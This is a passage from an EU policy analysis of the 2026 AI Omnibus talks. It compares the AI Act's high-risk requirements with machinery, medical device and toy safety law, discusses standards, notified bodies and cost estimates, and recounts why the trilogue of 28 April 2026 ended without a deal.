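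The rights argument is harder to answer when it concerns the organisations that use high-risk AI. The AI Act places duties on them as well as on the makers. A hospital, for example, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Parliament's twelve articles carried over only Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. The device would still have had to allow for human oversight, but the AI Act would no longer have required the hospital to have a competent person oversee it. Supporters of the exemption could say that health and workplace safety laws already bind hospitals and employers, but those laws are partly national, so the protection would have varied from country to country.

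### The risk of a gap while sectoral laws catch up

The presidency warned in the April note that moving the laws would leave medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery "largely exempted" from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. Parliament's "deemed" clause would have addressed this by making the relevant AI requirements part of sectoral law at once, but the presidency did not discuss that clause when it explained its objection. Its warning describes what would have happened if the laws had moved to Section B on the old terms, and overstates the effect of Parliament's full proposal.

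The laws already in Section B gave reason to worry about putting AI rules into sectoral laws. The draft that governments discussed in February contained a new scheme for testing Section B products in real-world conditions. Although the AI Act had been in force for about eighteen months, the scheme had to allow for the possibility that sectoral law did not yet contain the corresponding AI requirements. In that case, testers were to use Articles 8 to 15 as a benchmark.

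The AI Act's original amendments to the civil aviation regulation had missed some of the powers under which the Commission makes detailed rules, so the AI Omnibus included a correction. In comments printed in the same Council of the EU paper, Spain's aviation supervisor pointed out that the correction covered certain implementing acts but not the matching delegated acts, and asked whether this was deliberate or a drafting error. The drafters were on their second attempt at amending this one law, in a sector with experienced regulators, whereas Parliament was proposing to amend twelve laws in a few weeks.

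Finland's comments show that it saw this danger even though it supported a move. It wanted the AI requirements written directly into the medical device regulations, and said that if the Commission used a separate act instead, it should adopt it as quickly as possible so that manufacturers would know what applied to them.

Michael McNamara, Parliament's liberal co-rapporteur, also had doubts. According to The Next Web, he told Tech Policy Press that overlapping rules can be difficult to manage, but that shifting AI governance into sectoral laws could turn out to be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". That he said this while negotiating on a mandate that included Amendment 44 supports the view that his group had accepted the change as part of a bargain.

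Whether he was right depends on the part of the act. "Simplifying" is a reasonable description for the technical requirements, which Parliament's text kept. "Deregulatory" is accurate for the fines, quality management rules and users' duties that would have stopped applying, unless the sectoral laws already had equivalent provisions.

### Changing the law before it applies

The AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet applied to any product when Parliament voted to change how they would apply. Estimates of their costs and benefits were forecasts, which opponents of the change thought were a poor reason to redesign the law. López told his fellow ministers, "We do not want to go back on the AI Act". Companies that had begun preparing would also have done some of that work to meet rules that no longer applied to them.

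Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the work on AI standards at the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, made this argument most concretely. His committees were writing standards for one law with one set of requirements. In a LinkedIn post that Casovan quotes, he hoped the high-risk parts of the act would not change structurally, because such changes would "invalidate some of the foundations we have been working on".

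Supporters of the exemption can reply that the AI Omnibus was reopening the act anyway. The Council itself wanted new dates, and its presidency offered to rewrite the definition of a safety component. If the structure is wrong, correcting it is cheaper before manufacturers have built their compliance systems around it, and they would not need those systems until August 2028 under the new timetable. The work standards writers have already done is not a reason to keep a bad structure.

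Hallensleben's warning is more convincing as a point about delay. Much of the technical content would probably have survived, but the standards organisations would have had to fit it to twelve sectoral laws. Manufacturers, whom the change was meant to help, could have waited longer for the standards they most needed. The presidency listed the risk of further delays to standards among its reasons for leaving the structure alone.

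## Whether product safety laws cover the risks of AI

Parliament's case for moving products to Section B relied on the claim that sectoral laws already deal with most of the risk. Whether they do depends partly on how their wording compares with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the technical requirements for high-risk AI. A requirement adds little if the maker of a machine, a medical device or a toy already has to meet an equivalent one.

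The table compares these articles with the Machinery Regulation, the Medical Device Regulation and the Toy Safety Regulation as they stood before the AI Omnibus. "Covered" means the sectoral law requires roughly the same thing for safety purposes, even if it uses different words. "Partly" means it requires some of it. "Absent" means a maker would have only the general duty to sell a safe product. The machinery column is for systems that keep learning in use, because the strictest machinery rules apply only to them. The ratings are judgements, and a lawyer for either side could reasonably move several of them by one step.

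| AI Act requirement | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation | Toy Safety Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: manage risks throughout the system's life | Partly (Annex III, Part B) | Covered (Annex I, 3 and 4) | Partly (Article 25) |
| Article 10: use relevant and representative data for training and testing | Absent | Partly (Article 61; Annex I, 17.2) | Absent |
| Article 11: keep technical documentation | Partly (Annex IV) | Partly (Annexes II and III) | Partly (Article 27) |
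| Article 12: record events automatically | Partly (Annex III, 1.1.9 and 1.2.1) | Absent | Absent |
| Article 13: give users the information they need to interpret and use the output | Partly (Annex III, 1.1.2, 1.1.6 and 1.7.4) | Partly (Annex I, 4, 15.1 and 23) | Partly (Article 6) |
| Article 14: allow people to oversee the system and intervene | Covered (Annex III, 1.1.6, 1.2.1 and 1.2.4) | Partly (Annex I, 14.6 and 18.4) | Absent |
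| Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Covered (Annex III, 1.2.1 and 1.4.3) | Covered (Annex I, 15.1 and 17.1) | Absent |
| Article 15: cybersecurity | Covered (Annex III, 1.1.9 and 1.2.1) | Covered (Annex I, 17.2, 17.4 and 18.8) | Absent (left to other laws) |

Machinery law and medical device law cover the risks of AI about equally well, though their gaps differ, and toy law covers them much less well. All three laws require a technical file, but none requires as much detail as the AI Act on how the maker trained the model.

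The AI Act is least necessary for cybersecurity. Besides the sectoral rules, the EU has a general law on the security of connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the recitals of the amending law of July 2026, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them.

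### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation has the most explicit AI rules of the three because legislators wrote it partly to deal with AI. Its recitals cite a Commission report of February 2020, which found that existing product safety law, including the old machinery directive, had gaps in dealing with AI and robotics. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists six categories for which assessment by a notified body is compulsory, and two of them are systems that use machine learning for safety functions. The recitals justify this by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and the Commission's reason for having an AI Act is similar.

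EU machinery law is stricter than the AI Act in some respects. It requires five years of logs on interventions and safety software versions, and one year of data on the safety decisions of self-evolving systems. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. But the machinery logs are only for proving conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Logs under the AI Act also help the maker watch for problems after the sale and the user monitor the system in operation.

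The machinery rules on human oversight are good too. A self-evolving machine must, where relevant, communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and the stop must supplement other safeguards, not replace them. Makers must also avoid giving operators monitoring tasks that require long concentration. The idea behind this last rule predates AI, but it suits AI well because someone who watches a reliable system all day will eventually stop paying attention.

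The obvious gap is that the essential requirements in Annex III do not cover the quality of training data, even though dependence on data is one of the legislators' reasons for requiring an outside assessment. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical data against corruption, but this does not improve a data set that was poor to begin with.

A machine builder could reply that product safety law already regulates results, so a separate rule on training data is unnecessary. The law requires protective devices to prevent people from reaching moving parts while those parts are in motion. If a robot's vision system overlooks a kneeling worker, the robot fails that requirement, however carefully its maker chose the training images.

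This argument is probably right for conventional components, but it is weaker for machine learning because nobody can test a trained model in every situation where it will be used. A maker who tests mostly with people standing in good light may get excellent results and never learn how the model handles the kneeling worker. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA is a sectoral safety regulator, so its view suggests that drafters of general AI laws are not the only ones who care about training data.

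The machinery column would also show weaker coverage for a model that stops learning before sale. Its maker could argue that the duties to record safety decisions and to ensure the machine can be corrected do not apply. General rules on faults, tampering and emergency stops would still apply. Makers have a good reason to freeze their models, because the regulation forbids any change during learning that could create a hazard. The best AI provisions in machinery law may therefore not apply to many of the AI systems that machine builders sell.

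EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes that in August 2026 there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation to turn its provisions into detailed technical guidance. At least part of the industry did not see the regulation and the AI Act as duplicates. When the regulation came out, the farm machinery association CEMA told its members that the coming AI law would "impose additional requirements" on machine-learning systems.

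### Medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) predates the AI Act by seven years and has no rules specifically on AI, but its rules on risk are the closest match in the table. Makers must first design risks out, then add protection such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. They must also treat risk management as a "continuous iterative process throughout the entire lifecycle of a device" (reprinted in Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). Article 9 of the AI Act uses almost the same words, which makes this the best example of true duplication for critics to cite.

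Annex I of the medical device regulation (European Union, 2017) also sets safety and performance requirements for software. Makers must develop it according to the state of the art, verify and validate it, and ensure that it performs repeatably and reliably. Diagnostic devices must be sufficiently accurate, and their makers must state the limits of that accuracy. The repeatability requirement is awkward for a model that keeps learning, since the same scan could produce one result in March and another in June. Device law may therefore restrict continued learning more than the AI Act does.

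Annex I requires a device that monitors patients to sound an alarm when their condition becomes dangerous, but it contains no general duty to record what the software did. If triage software told a hospital that a patient could wait, and the patient then collapsed, investigators would want to know which version was running, what data it received and what it recommended. Many makers would keep such records anyway, but the AI Act would require them to.

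The most relevant official document is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), published on 19 June. It is joint guidance from the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, and the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities. According to a summary by the certification organisation NSF, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the AI Act brings new requirements for data governance, transparency, human oversight and post-market monitoring.

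The first three items agree with the table, where device law is only partly equivalent. The fourth is more surprising because device makers already have to document post-market surveillance and use its findings in their risk management. Calling the fourth item "new" therefore probably overstates what the AI Act adds.

The guidance also confirms that device makers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing systems, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains. But the two bodies wrote it for makers who had to comply with both laws, so they had no reason to consider whether device law could have covered the risks of AI with a few amendments.

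The Commission came closer to addressing that question in December 2025, when it proposed moving the device regulations to Section B. In the explanatory memorandum to that *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, it described the proposal as complementary to EU policy on AI because its tools "pursue the same objectives" as the existing provisions. This is a weaker claim than saying that the requirements are the same, since two laws can both aim at safe diagnosis while only one requires the manufacturer to keep logs.

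### Toys

The European Union's new toy rules, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), contain no specific safety requirements for hazards from AI because, under Recital 14, toys with AI must comply with the AI Act. The low marks in the toy column therefore result from the legislators' deliberate choice to leave these hazards to the AI Act.

Parliament and the Council adopted the toy safety regulation on 26 November 2025. On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted to remove toys from the AI Act's direct scope. The vote was less inconsistent with the regulation than it might seem, because Parliament's "deemed" clause would have brought the relevant technical requirements into toy law. But a recital that Parliament had recently approved weighed against the argument that toy law already covered AI.

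Toy law includes a general requirement that a toy must not endanger health or safety when children use it in a foreseeable way. According to the recitals, some toys met every specific requirement of the old directive and still put children at risk, and the new law ensures that authorities can act in such cases. A general duty is more useful for removing a dangerous toy than for showing its designer how to test a speech model.

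The conformity assessment has a similar weakness. A toy maker who follows harmonised standards that cover the relevant safety requirements can assess the toy without an outside body. Toy law has no specific AI requirements for those standards to cover, so a toy could pass without any outsider examining its AI model. The AI Act allows this self-assessment for high-risk systems only if the maker also applies standards that cover the AI requirements.

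Toy law may protect children's mental health better than the AI Act. Makers of toys to which the AI Act applies must consider children's particular vulnerabilities in their safety assessment. The European Parliament's press release on the new rules, *Toy safety*, adds that makers should, where appropriate, ensure that digital toys do not put children's mental health at risk. A doll that chats through a language model and encourages a lonely child to depend on it would fall under the AI Act's high-risk requirements only if the software counted as a safety component and the toy met the condition on third-party assessment. Toy law would still require the manufacturer to consider children's vulnerabilities.

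The AI Act's rules on information and oversight also do not fully suit toys. They are easiest to apply when a hospital or factory uses the system professionally, but parents at home are not "deployers" under the act.

Toy law will offer even this much protection only from 1 August 2030, the date that the testing company Bureau Veritas gives for toys newly placed on the market. Until then, makers can keep following the 2009 toy directive. Under the timetable that both Parliament and the Council supported, the AI Act's requirements would apply to high-risk AI in toys two years earlier, in 2028.

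### Bias and fundamental rights

The table leaves out the purpose of each requirement, which matters most for bias. According to the recitals of the amending law, the AI Act's duty covers biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Sectoral safety laws can deal with the first kind, but they do little about the other two if nobody gets hurt.

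Machinery law deals reasonably well with bias that makes a machine unsafe. Makers must allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and under the recitals, standards writers should take account of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. An assessor could therefore reject a robot as unsafe if it fails to detect wheelchair users. But the law was not written for bias that leaves everyone safe. For example, a robot might detect everyone but slow down much more around wheelchair users, who then miss their output targets and may lose pay because of their disability.

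With medical devices, bias and injury are harder to separate, since triage software that underrates one group's symptoms also delays their treatment. Device law requires the maker to weigh each remaining risk, and the overall risk, against the benefits and judge them acceptable. It doesn't explicitly require the maker to do this separately for each group of patients.

Clinical evaluation might reveal the problem anyway. But when the Commission reviewed device law, it found that clinical evidence was sometimes incomplete and that notified bodies assessed it inconsistently, according to the memorandum to its December 2025 proposal. The specialist publisher GMP Publishing says the joint guidance of June 2025 clarifies several topics, including bias mitigation as part of data governance under the AI Act.

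The AI Act also helps makers look for bias. To check whether triage software works equally well for patients of different ethnic origins, a company needs data on ethnic origin, which data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. None of the three sectoral laws contains a comparable permission, although device makers may be able to rely on other exceptions for health data.

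Germany's narrower proposal would move machines to Section B and leave devices where they are. Device law covers the technical requirements about as well as machinery law does, so the table doesn't support treating the two differently on technical grounds. The justification has to come from bias and rights, where the case for keeping devices under the act is stronger.

### What accident data could add

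Comparing the laws can show which duties would disappear, but not how many injuries those duties would prevent. A notified body that examines a safety component that learns will probably ask about its training data, even though machinery law has no rule on this. If so, the gap in the table matters less than it seems. A data rule would also achieve little if the assessor can't tell a good data set from a bad one.

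Enforcement records could help settle whether product safety laws cover the risks of AI, but almost none existed in April 2026 because neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor the new machinery and toy rules applied yet. Only medical device law had applied for several years. The Commission's review of it concluded that patients were beginning to benefit, but that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate. That finding covers medical devices in general, most of which contain no AI.

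EU machinery law required member states to supply data on accidents and damage to health by 20 July 2025, and requires them to do so every five years after that. The data must cover at least the preceding four years and draw on sources such as the EU's statistics on accidents at work and its alert system for dangerous products. The Commission had to report on the results by 20 July 2026 and assess whether the data were good enough. It can use such evidence to change the list of machines that need stricter assessment.

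This first round could provide little evidence about AI because it covered machines sold under the old directive. Later rounds will be more useful if accident investigators record whether a machine-learning system was involved and why it failed. Several injuries caused by poor training data in machines that had passed their assessment would be strong evidence for a separate data rule. Years of widespread use without such cases would support the machine builders' position.

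### What regulators have done for the products already in Section B

Moving a product to Section B makes sense only if someone then adds AI requirements to its sectoral law, unless Parliament's "deemed" clause adds them immediately. Cars, trains and aircraft have been in Section B since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so their regulators' progress is the best available evidence of how well this works.

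Aviation has a visible programme of work, which EASA described in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026:

- In May 2023, EASA published the second version of its AI roadmap.
- In March 2024, it issued revised guidance for AI that assists people or works with them.
- On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements.
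- On 3 June 2026, it published a proposed third version of its guidance.

The first two steps came before the AI Act entered into force, and the last two are proposals. The consultation on NPA 2025-07 ran for three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Aviation therefore had a draft framework but no finished rules based on the act when the trilogue failed in April 2026, almost 21 months after the act entered into force. EASA's September paper reports no adopted rules either.

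The AI Act's requirements for Section A products, such as lifts and toys, were not due to apply until August 2027, and the negotiators were about to delay them by another year. EASA could still finish its work before the makers of those products have to comply.

EASA's work is encouraging for supporters of Section B. The agency wants evidence on how developers select and label data, and on whether the data are representative. It wants people to have a workable role, with training and a way to override the system, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The work also covers fairness and non-discrimination, which one might have expected a safety regulator to leave out.

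EASA also matches its requirements to the risk in ways that would be difficult under a general law. An AI tool whose output is used in safety work must go through qualification, the formal process of showing that users can rely on it, though it may not need to if someone fully and independently checks the output. Manufacturers hoped to get this kind of tailoring from sectoral rules.

But EASA started with common AI rules for all aviation sectors, rather than separate ones for drones, air traffic control and maintenance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, reports that EASA regards this new horizontal framework as the most significant change in its proposal. EASA says on its page for the proposal that it wants to begin with the areas the AI Act identifies and allow for others later. It is writing the rules once and then fitting them to each area,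 as the Council argues the EU should do on a larger scale with the AI Act.

Aviation is also a favourable test case because EASA has its own technical staff, was working on AI before the act existed, and could draw on a research project about data quality and model robustness. Toys and lifts have no comparable EU agency, so their rules will probably develop more slowly.

For vehicles and rail, the clearest evidence is in the amending law. In July 2026, nearly two years after the AI Act entered into force, EU legislators still used the future tense when they wrote that Section B laws would take in the AI requirements. That passage gives no date, although the same law moves machinery to Section B and sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for it, as EUROGIP reports. The EU does regulate cars with AI, and has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. But those rules are older than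 the AI Act, so they do not show that the Act's instruction to take the high-risk requirements into account has had any effect.

Parliament's "deemed" clause would have avoided the wait for binding requirements under the twelve laws Parliament wanted to move, but someone would still have had to work out what those requirements mean for each type of product, as EASA is doing for aviation. EASA published its first draft of what the high-risk requirements mean for aviation about fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force, and still had to adapt it to each area. Under Parliament's text, makers of lifts, toys and pressure equipment could have faced binding AI requirements before anyone had worked out what they meant for those products.

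## How much duplication there is and how else it could be reduced

Manufacturers who complain about double regulation usually mean two kinds of work. One is duplicated work, such as writing one risk assessment for the machinery file and another for the AI file. The other is additional work that machinery law does not require, such as checking whether training images include kneeling workers. Better procedures can remove duplication, but additional work disappears only if legislators drop the requirements behind it, and Parliament's text kept most of the technical requirements. The argument from duplication therefore depends on how far the AI Act already let manufacturers do the work for both laws together.

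### What the 2024 act let manufacturers combine

Five provisions connected the act to the Section A laws. For the maker of the robot vision system, with machinery law still in Section A, they would have worked like this:

1. Under Article 8(2), the maker had to comply fully with both laws but could put the AI tests and documents into the files and procedures that machinery law already required.
2. Under Article 9(10), it could add AI hazards to its existing risk management, so that a failed brake and a missed worker appeared in the same analysis.
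3. Under Article 17(3), it could include the AI Act's quality procedures in any quality management system that sectoral law required.
4. Under Article 40, the Commission had to ask for AI standards that were consistent with the product standards, so that engineers would not get contradictory instructions.
5. Under Article 43(3), the maker went through the machinery assessment once, with the AI requirements as part of it. The notified body could examine the training data, ask for more tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself.

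As written, these provisions remove most of the repeated paperwork. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in one recital that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", but five recitals later it states that the act and machinery law "might lead to overlaps".

The provisions help some manufacturers more than others. Article 17(3) is most useful to makers of medical devices, because device law already requires them to run a quality management system. Machinery law requires one only if the maker chooses an assessment procedure based on it. A small robot company that has a notified body examine its design instead might have to build the AI Act's quality system from scratch. Article 17(3) would not reduce that work, because the company has no existing system to combine with the new one.

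Simpler requirements would help that company more than combined ones would. The 2024 act let microenterprises use a simplified quality management system, and the amending law extends this to all small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the original proposal, estimates that about 7,000 more companies would benefit.

Although the amending law was meant to simplify the rules, it also made the single assessment slightly longer. In the 2024 version of Article 43(3), the sectoral assessment covered the AI Act's technical requirements and parts of the act's own procedure for checking documentation and data. The new version also requires the notified body to assess the quality management system under Article 17. The legislators describe this as a technical correction and confirm that manufacturers can include the AI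 in their existing quality system.

### Missing standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. In April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that work due that August would continue into 2026. In October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they agreed to skip the usual formal vote if a draft got a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members and others comment. They would then deal with those comments in the next version.

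CEN and CENELEC had not published any standards for the AI Act when the April talks failed. The first, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and companies that follow it can now rely on the presumption of conformity. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft for enquiry in May.

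This order does not suit product makers. A sectoral law may give them the option of doing without a notified body, but to use it for a product with high-risk AI, they also need AI standards or Commission specifications that cover all the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 does not count towards this because it covers quality management, which is in Article 17. The option seems of little use until the remaining standards or equivalent specifications exist.

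The legislators also told the Commission to request, "without undue delay", joint standards for companies that must comply with both laws. These could reduce duplication more than any of the five original provisions, because an engineer could follow one document instead of reconciling two. But according to a recital, they should build on the standards already cited under each law. Only one AI standard had been cited by October 2026, so the joint standards will probably come last. Parliament's exemption would not have ended the wait, because manufacturers would have needed standards under it too.

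### Notified bodies and authorities

Under Article 43(3) of the 2024 act, a sectoral notified body could assess high-risk AI without being designated again if the authority that designated it under sectoral law had also checked its independence and its competence in AI. The competence check is the difficulty, since an authority that designated a lift inspector in 2015 had little reason to check its knowledge of training data.

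Member states were slow to name the authorities that could have made the check. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national preparations, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies to assess AI in medical devices. The European Commission expected most of the resulting costs to be indirect. A manufacturer might have to wait to sell its product, or pay more to use a notified body in another country.

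The amending law makes designation easier. A body that works under several Section A laws needs only one designation under the AI Act, which covers all of them. It can also use the single application that the Commission proposed, but only if its sectoral law provides for one.

Existing bodies can meanwhile assess AI under their sectoral designation, but this power may end too early. According to a recital, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI requirements apply to products in August 2028. Article 43(3) is less clear, because it sets 28 January 2028 as the deadline for these bodies to apply for designation but does not state that their power ends then. If the recital is right, a manufacturer that leaves its assessment until spring 2028 will need a body that has already received that designation.

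Manufacturers also worry about dealing with two sets of authorities, although a lift maker gets a second one only if its country chooses to add it. In a Commission survey of AI Pact signatories (companies that had pledged to prepare early for the act), 57% of respondents expected fragmented supervision to be a challenge. These respondents may want opposite solutions, depending on what they sell. If a country divides supervision among its product authorities, a lift maker keeps the authority it knows, but a company that sells AI software to several industries must deal with several of them. A single national AI authority would help the software company but give the lift maker a second supervisor.

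### How many companies and products are affected

The overlap affects only products whose AI meets both conditions of Article 6(1), and the Commission's staff document gives no official count of them. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how many companies develop high-risk AI of any kind. About 222,750 EU companies have at least ten employees and use AI. If a third of them also develop it, and 10% of those developers make high-risk AI, the total is 7,425 companies. The 10% is the middle of the 5% to 15% range in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, and the full range would give roughly 3,700 to 11,100.

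That number also includes developers of recruitment and credit scoring software, so makers of Section A products can only be part of it. But the estimate leaves out very small companies and manufacturers based outside the EU, and it probably also misses manufacturers that buy their AI from a supplier. The act treats a company that sells a robot under its own name with a high-risk vision system inside as the provider of that system, even if someone else trained the model.

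The share of AI products affected by the overlap will differ widely between sectors and is probably largest for medical devices, although machinery received more political attention. Medical software is often a device in its own right, and the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. By contrast, much factory AI, such as software that schedules routine maintenance, will usually not count as a safety component.

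Estimates from before July 2026 will also be too high for radio equipment. The amending law excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals.

### What the cost estimates cover

The European Commission admitted that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs companies, because most of it did not yet apply. Its 2021 impact assessment had put the cost of high-risk AI at no more than about €10,000 per company, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Those figures are largely outdated because Parliament and the Council later changed the draft they were based on. The Commission still based its new estimates on the 2021 totals for all companies, which were €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification.

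The new evidence came from the AI Pact survey, which ran from 16 to 30 September 2025 and received 44 responses. Almost half came from companies with more than 750 employees, and respondents chose which sections to answer. One question asked how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards or similar tools:

| Expected increase in cost | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
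| 50% to 80% | 13.33% |
| 20% to 50% | 26.67% |
| No figure given | The rest, about 40% |

The Commission concluded that costs would rise by 34% on average. It does not show the calculation, but you get exactly 34% by taking the midpoint of each band, using 80% for the top one, and counting respondents who gave no figure as zero. Leaving those respondents out would raise the average to about 57%. Judging by the percentages, only 15 or 30 companies answered the question. Applying the 34% to the 2021 baseline gives savings of €68 million to €204 million a year from postponing the high-risk rules until standards are ready.

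The Commission expected its changes to the AI Act to save about €297 million to €433 million a year. Between half and three quarters of that would come from relaxing the duty to train staff in AI, which is unrelated to product safety laws. Smaller savings would come from lighter documentation for mid-sized companies, fewer database entries and more central supervision of some AI systems. The Commission wrote that it lacked reliable evidence to estimate the financial effect of its other measures, including the single application for notified bodies. No part of the total is an estimate of the extra cost to manufacturers when two laws apply to the same product.

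Industry groups have sometimes used much larger numbers. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a sign of the "genuine scale of the problem", but that is the Commission's figure for its whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules. The AI Act changes would save at most €1.3 billion over three years, and none of that would come from reducing the overlap with product laws.

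In the Commission's consultations, companies seemed more bothered by uncertainty than by duplication. In a panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% named uncertainty about the act's scope and rules as a difficulty, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and only 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication with existing procedures. In the AI Pact survey, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance.

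These results support the Council's preference for guidelines, but they don't refute the manufacturers' case. Both surveys covered companies in general, and a developer of recruitment software, for example, doesn't have to comply with machinery law. When the Commission asked for evidence more widely, all groups of respondents expressed concern about how the AI Act fits with other EU laws, and companies often asked for compliance with one law to count under another. All groups, though, wanted targeted changes rather than a major overhaul.

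### How to measure the overlap

To measure the overlap, researchers would have to record the hours and fees spent on individual products and separate repeated work from additional work. They would also have to exclude work that the sectoral law requires anyway. The sample should include small companies and manufacturers that already use the combined procedures, since otherwise researchers would count duplication that the act lets companies avoid.

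Researchers could start measuring duplication before August 2028 through trial assessments, in which a notified body examines the same product under sectoral law alone and then under both sectoral law and the AI Act. An independent party should keep the records, because manufacturers and the Commission both have an interest in the result.

The amending law moved machinery to Section B and left lifts in Section A, which will make a better comparison possible later. A company that sells the same person-detection software to makers of robots and lifts will then have customers under both systems, and differences in those customers' paperwork and assessment fees would be fairly good evidence of how much the second law adds to both. If most of the extra hours go into repeating work, joint standards and a single assessment could remove much of the burden without an exemption. If most go into work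 that only the AI Act requires, manufacturers' real objection is to the Act's requirements rather than to the duplication, and moving a product to Section B will help them only to the extent that the sectoral rules omit those requirements.

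## Why the talks of 28 April 2026 ended without a deal

Nobody had such measurements in April 2026, so the negotiators could only bargain over how to treat AI in products. They had already agreed on most of the rest of the AI Omnibus. The most direct explanation for the failure is that Parliament's negotiators wanted to move at least some product laws out of Section A, while nearly all the member states had told their presidency six days earlier that they opposed moving any. The 2 August deadline was meant to force a compromise, but it was still far enough away for both sides to risk another round.

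### How the negotiation went

At the first political trilogue, on 26 March, the three institutions set out their priorities and gave their officials a broad mandate to work on the text. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* describes a negotiating document of 15 April that already recorded several agreements, mostly on technical details. MLex's *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes* (2026) reports that the settled points included staff training in AI, the legal basis for processing sensitive data, and the duty to register systems that their providers do not consider high-risk.

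On 17 April, with five political topics left, the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note asking how far it could go on each. When the ambassadors met on 22 April, they gave it some room on all five but also set red lines. A second note to the ambassadors, dated 30 April, records "near unanimous opposition" at that meeting to moving all or some of the sectoral laws to Section B. The presidency therefore went into the talks with several concessions to offer but, it seems, no authority to move even one law.

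The talks began at 1100 GMT (1 p.m. local time) on 28 April, according to *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026), the Reuters report that many other outlets relied on. They broke down about thirteen hours later, at around 2 a.m., so the "twelve hours" in most reports is either rounded or leaves out breaks.

During the session, the presidency offered Parliament a larger package than the one it had prepared on 17 April. The note of 30 April describes "a brief moment" when Parliament seemed about to accept it. Parliament then told the Council that the package was not enough, and the negotiators agreed to meet again.

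According to Foo, a Cypriot official confirmed that the two sides could not agree. The two co-rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, had been due to brief journalists on the Wednesday, but Computerworld's *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026) reports that the briefing was cancelled at the last moment and that neither office immediately explained why. Kokalari said in comments published by the IAPP that Parliament had a strong mandate and needed more time, and that the Council had to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy".

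Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member who negotiated for the Greens, said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared faced "regulatory chaos". Her point about chaos is fair, since companies no longer knew which deadline would apply. But it is doubtful that Big Tech was celebrating. The rules for generative AI and for Annex III systems would have applied sooner if the AI Omnibus had failed, and the director of DOT Europe, a lobby group for online platforms, called the breakdown a setback.

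Press reports also disagree about where the talks took place. Casovan and heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* place them in Brussels, but they were almost certainly held in Strasbourg. The note of 17 April to the ambassadors gave Strasbourg as the trilogue's venue, the cancelled press briefing was to take place there, and iubenda's *AI Omnibus deal looks close, with one open question*, a software company's newsletter, also puts the session there. The mistake may have spread from the Brussels dateline on the Reuters story, which only shows where the agency filed it.

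### The other open questions

Products were one of five topics on the agenda. The table shows the other four.

| Topic | Council | Parliament | Distance on 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | Narrow ban on both | Narrow ban on both | Agreed in principle, with some wording open |
| Supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider | Only the Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, but national authorities may step in if it does not act | One point of principle |
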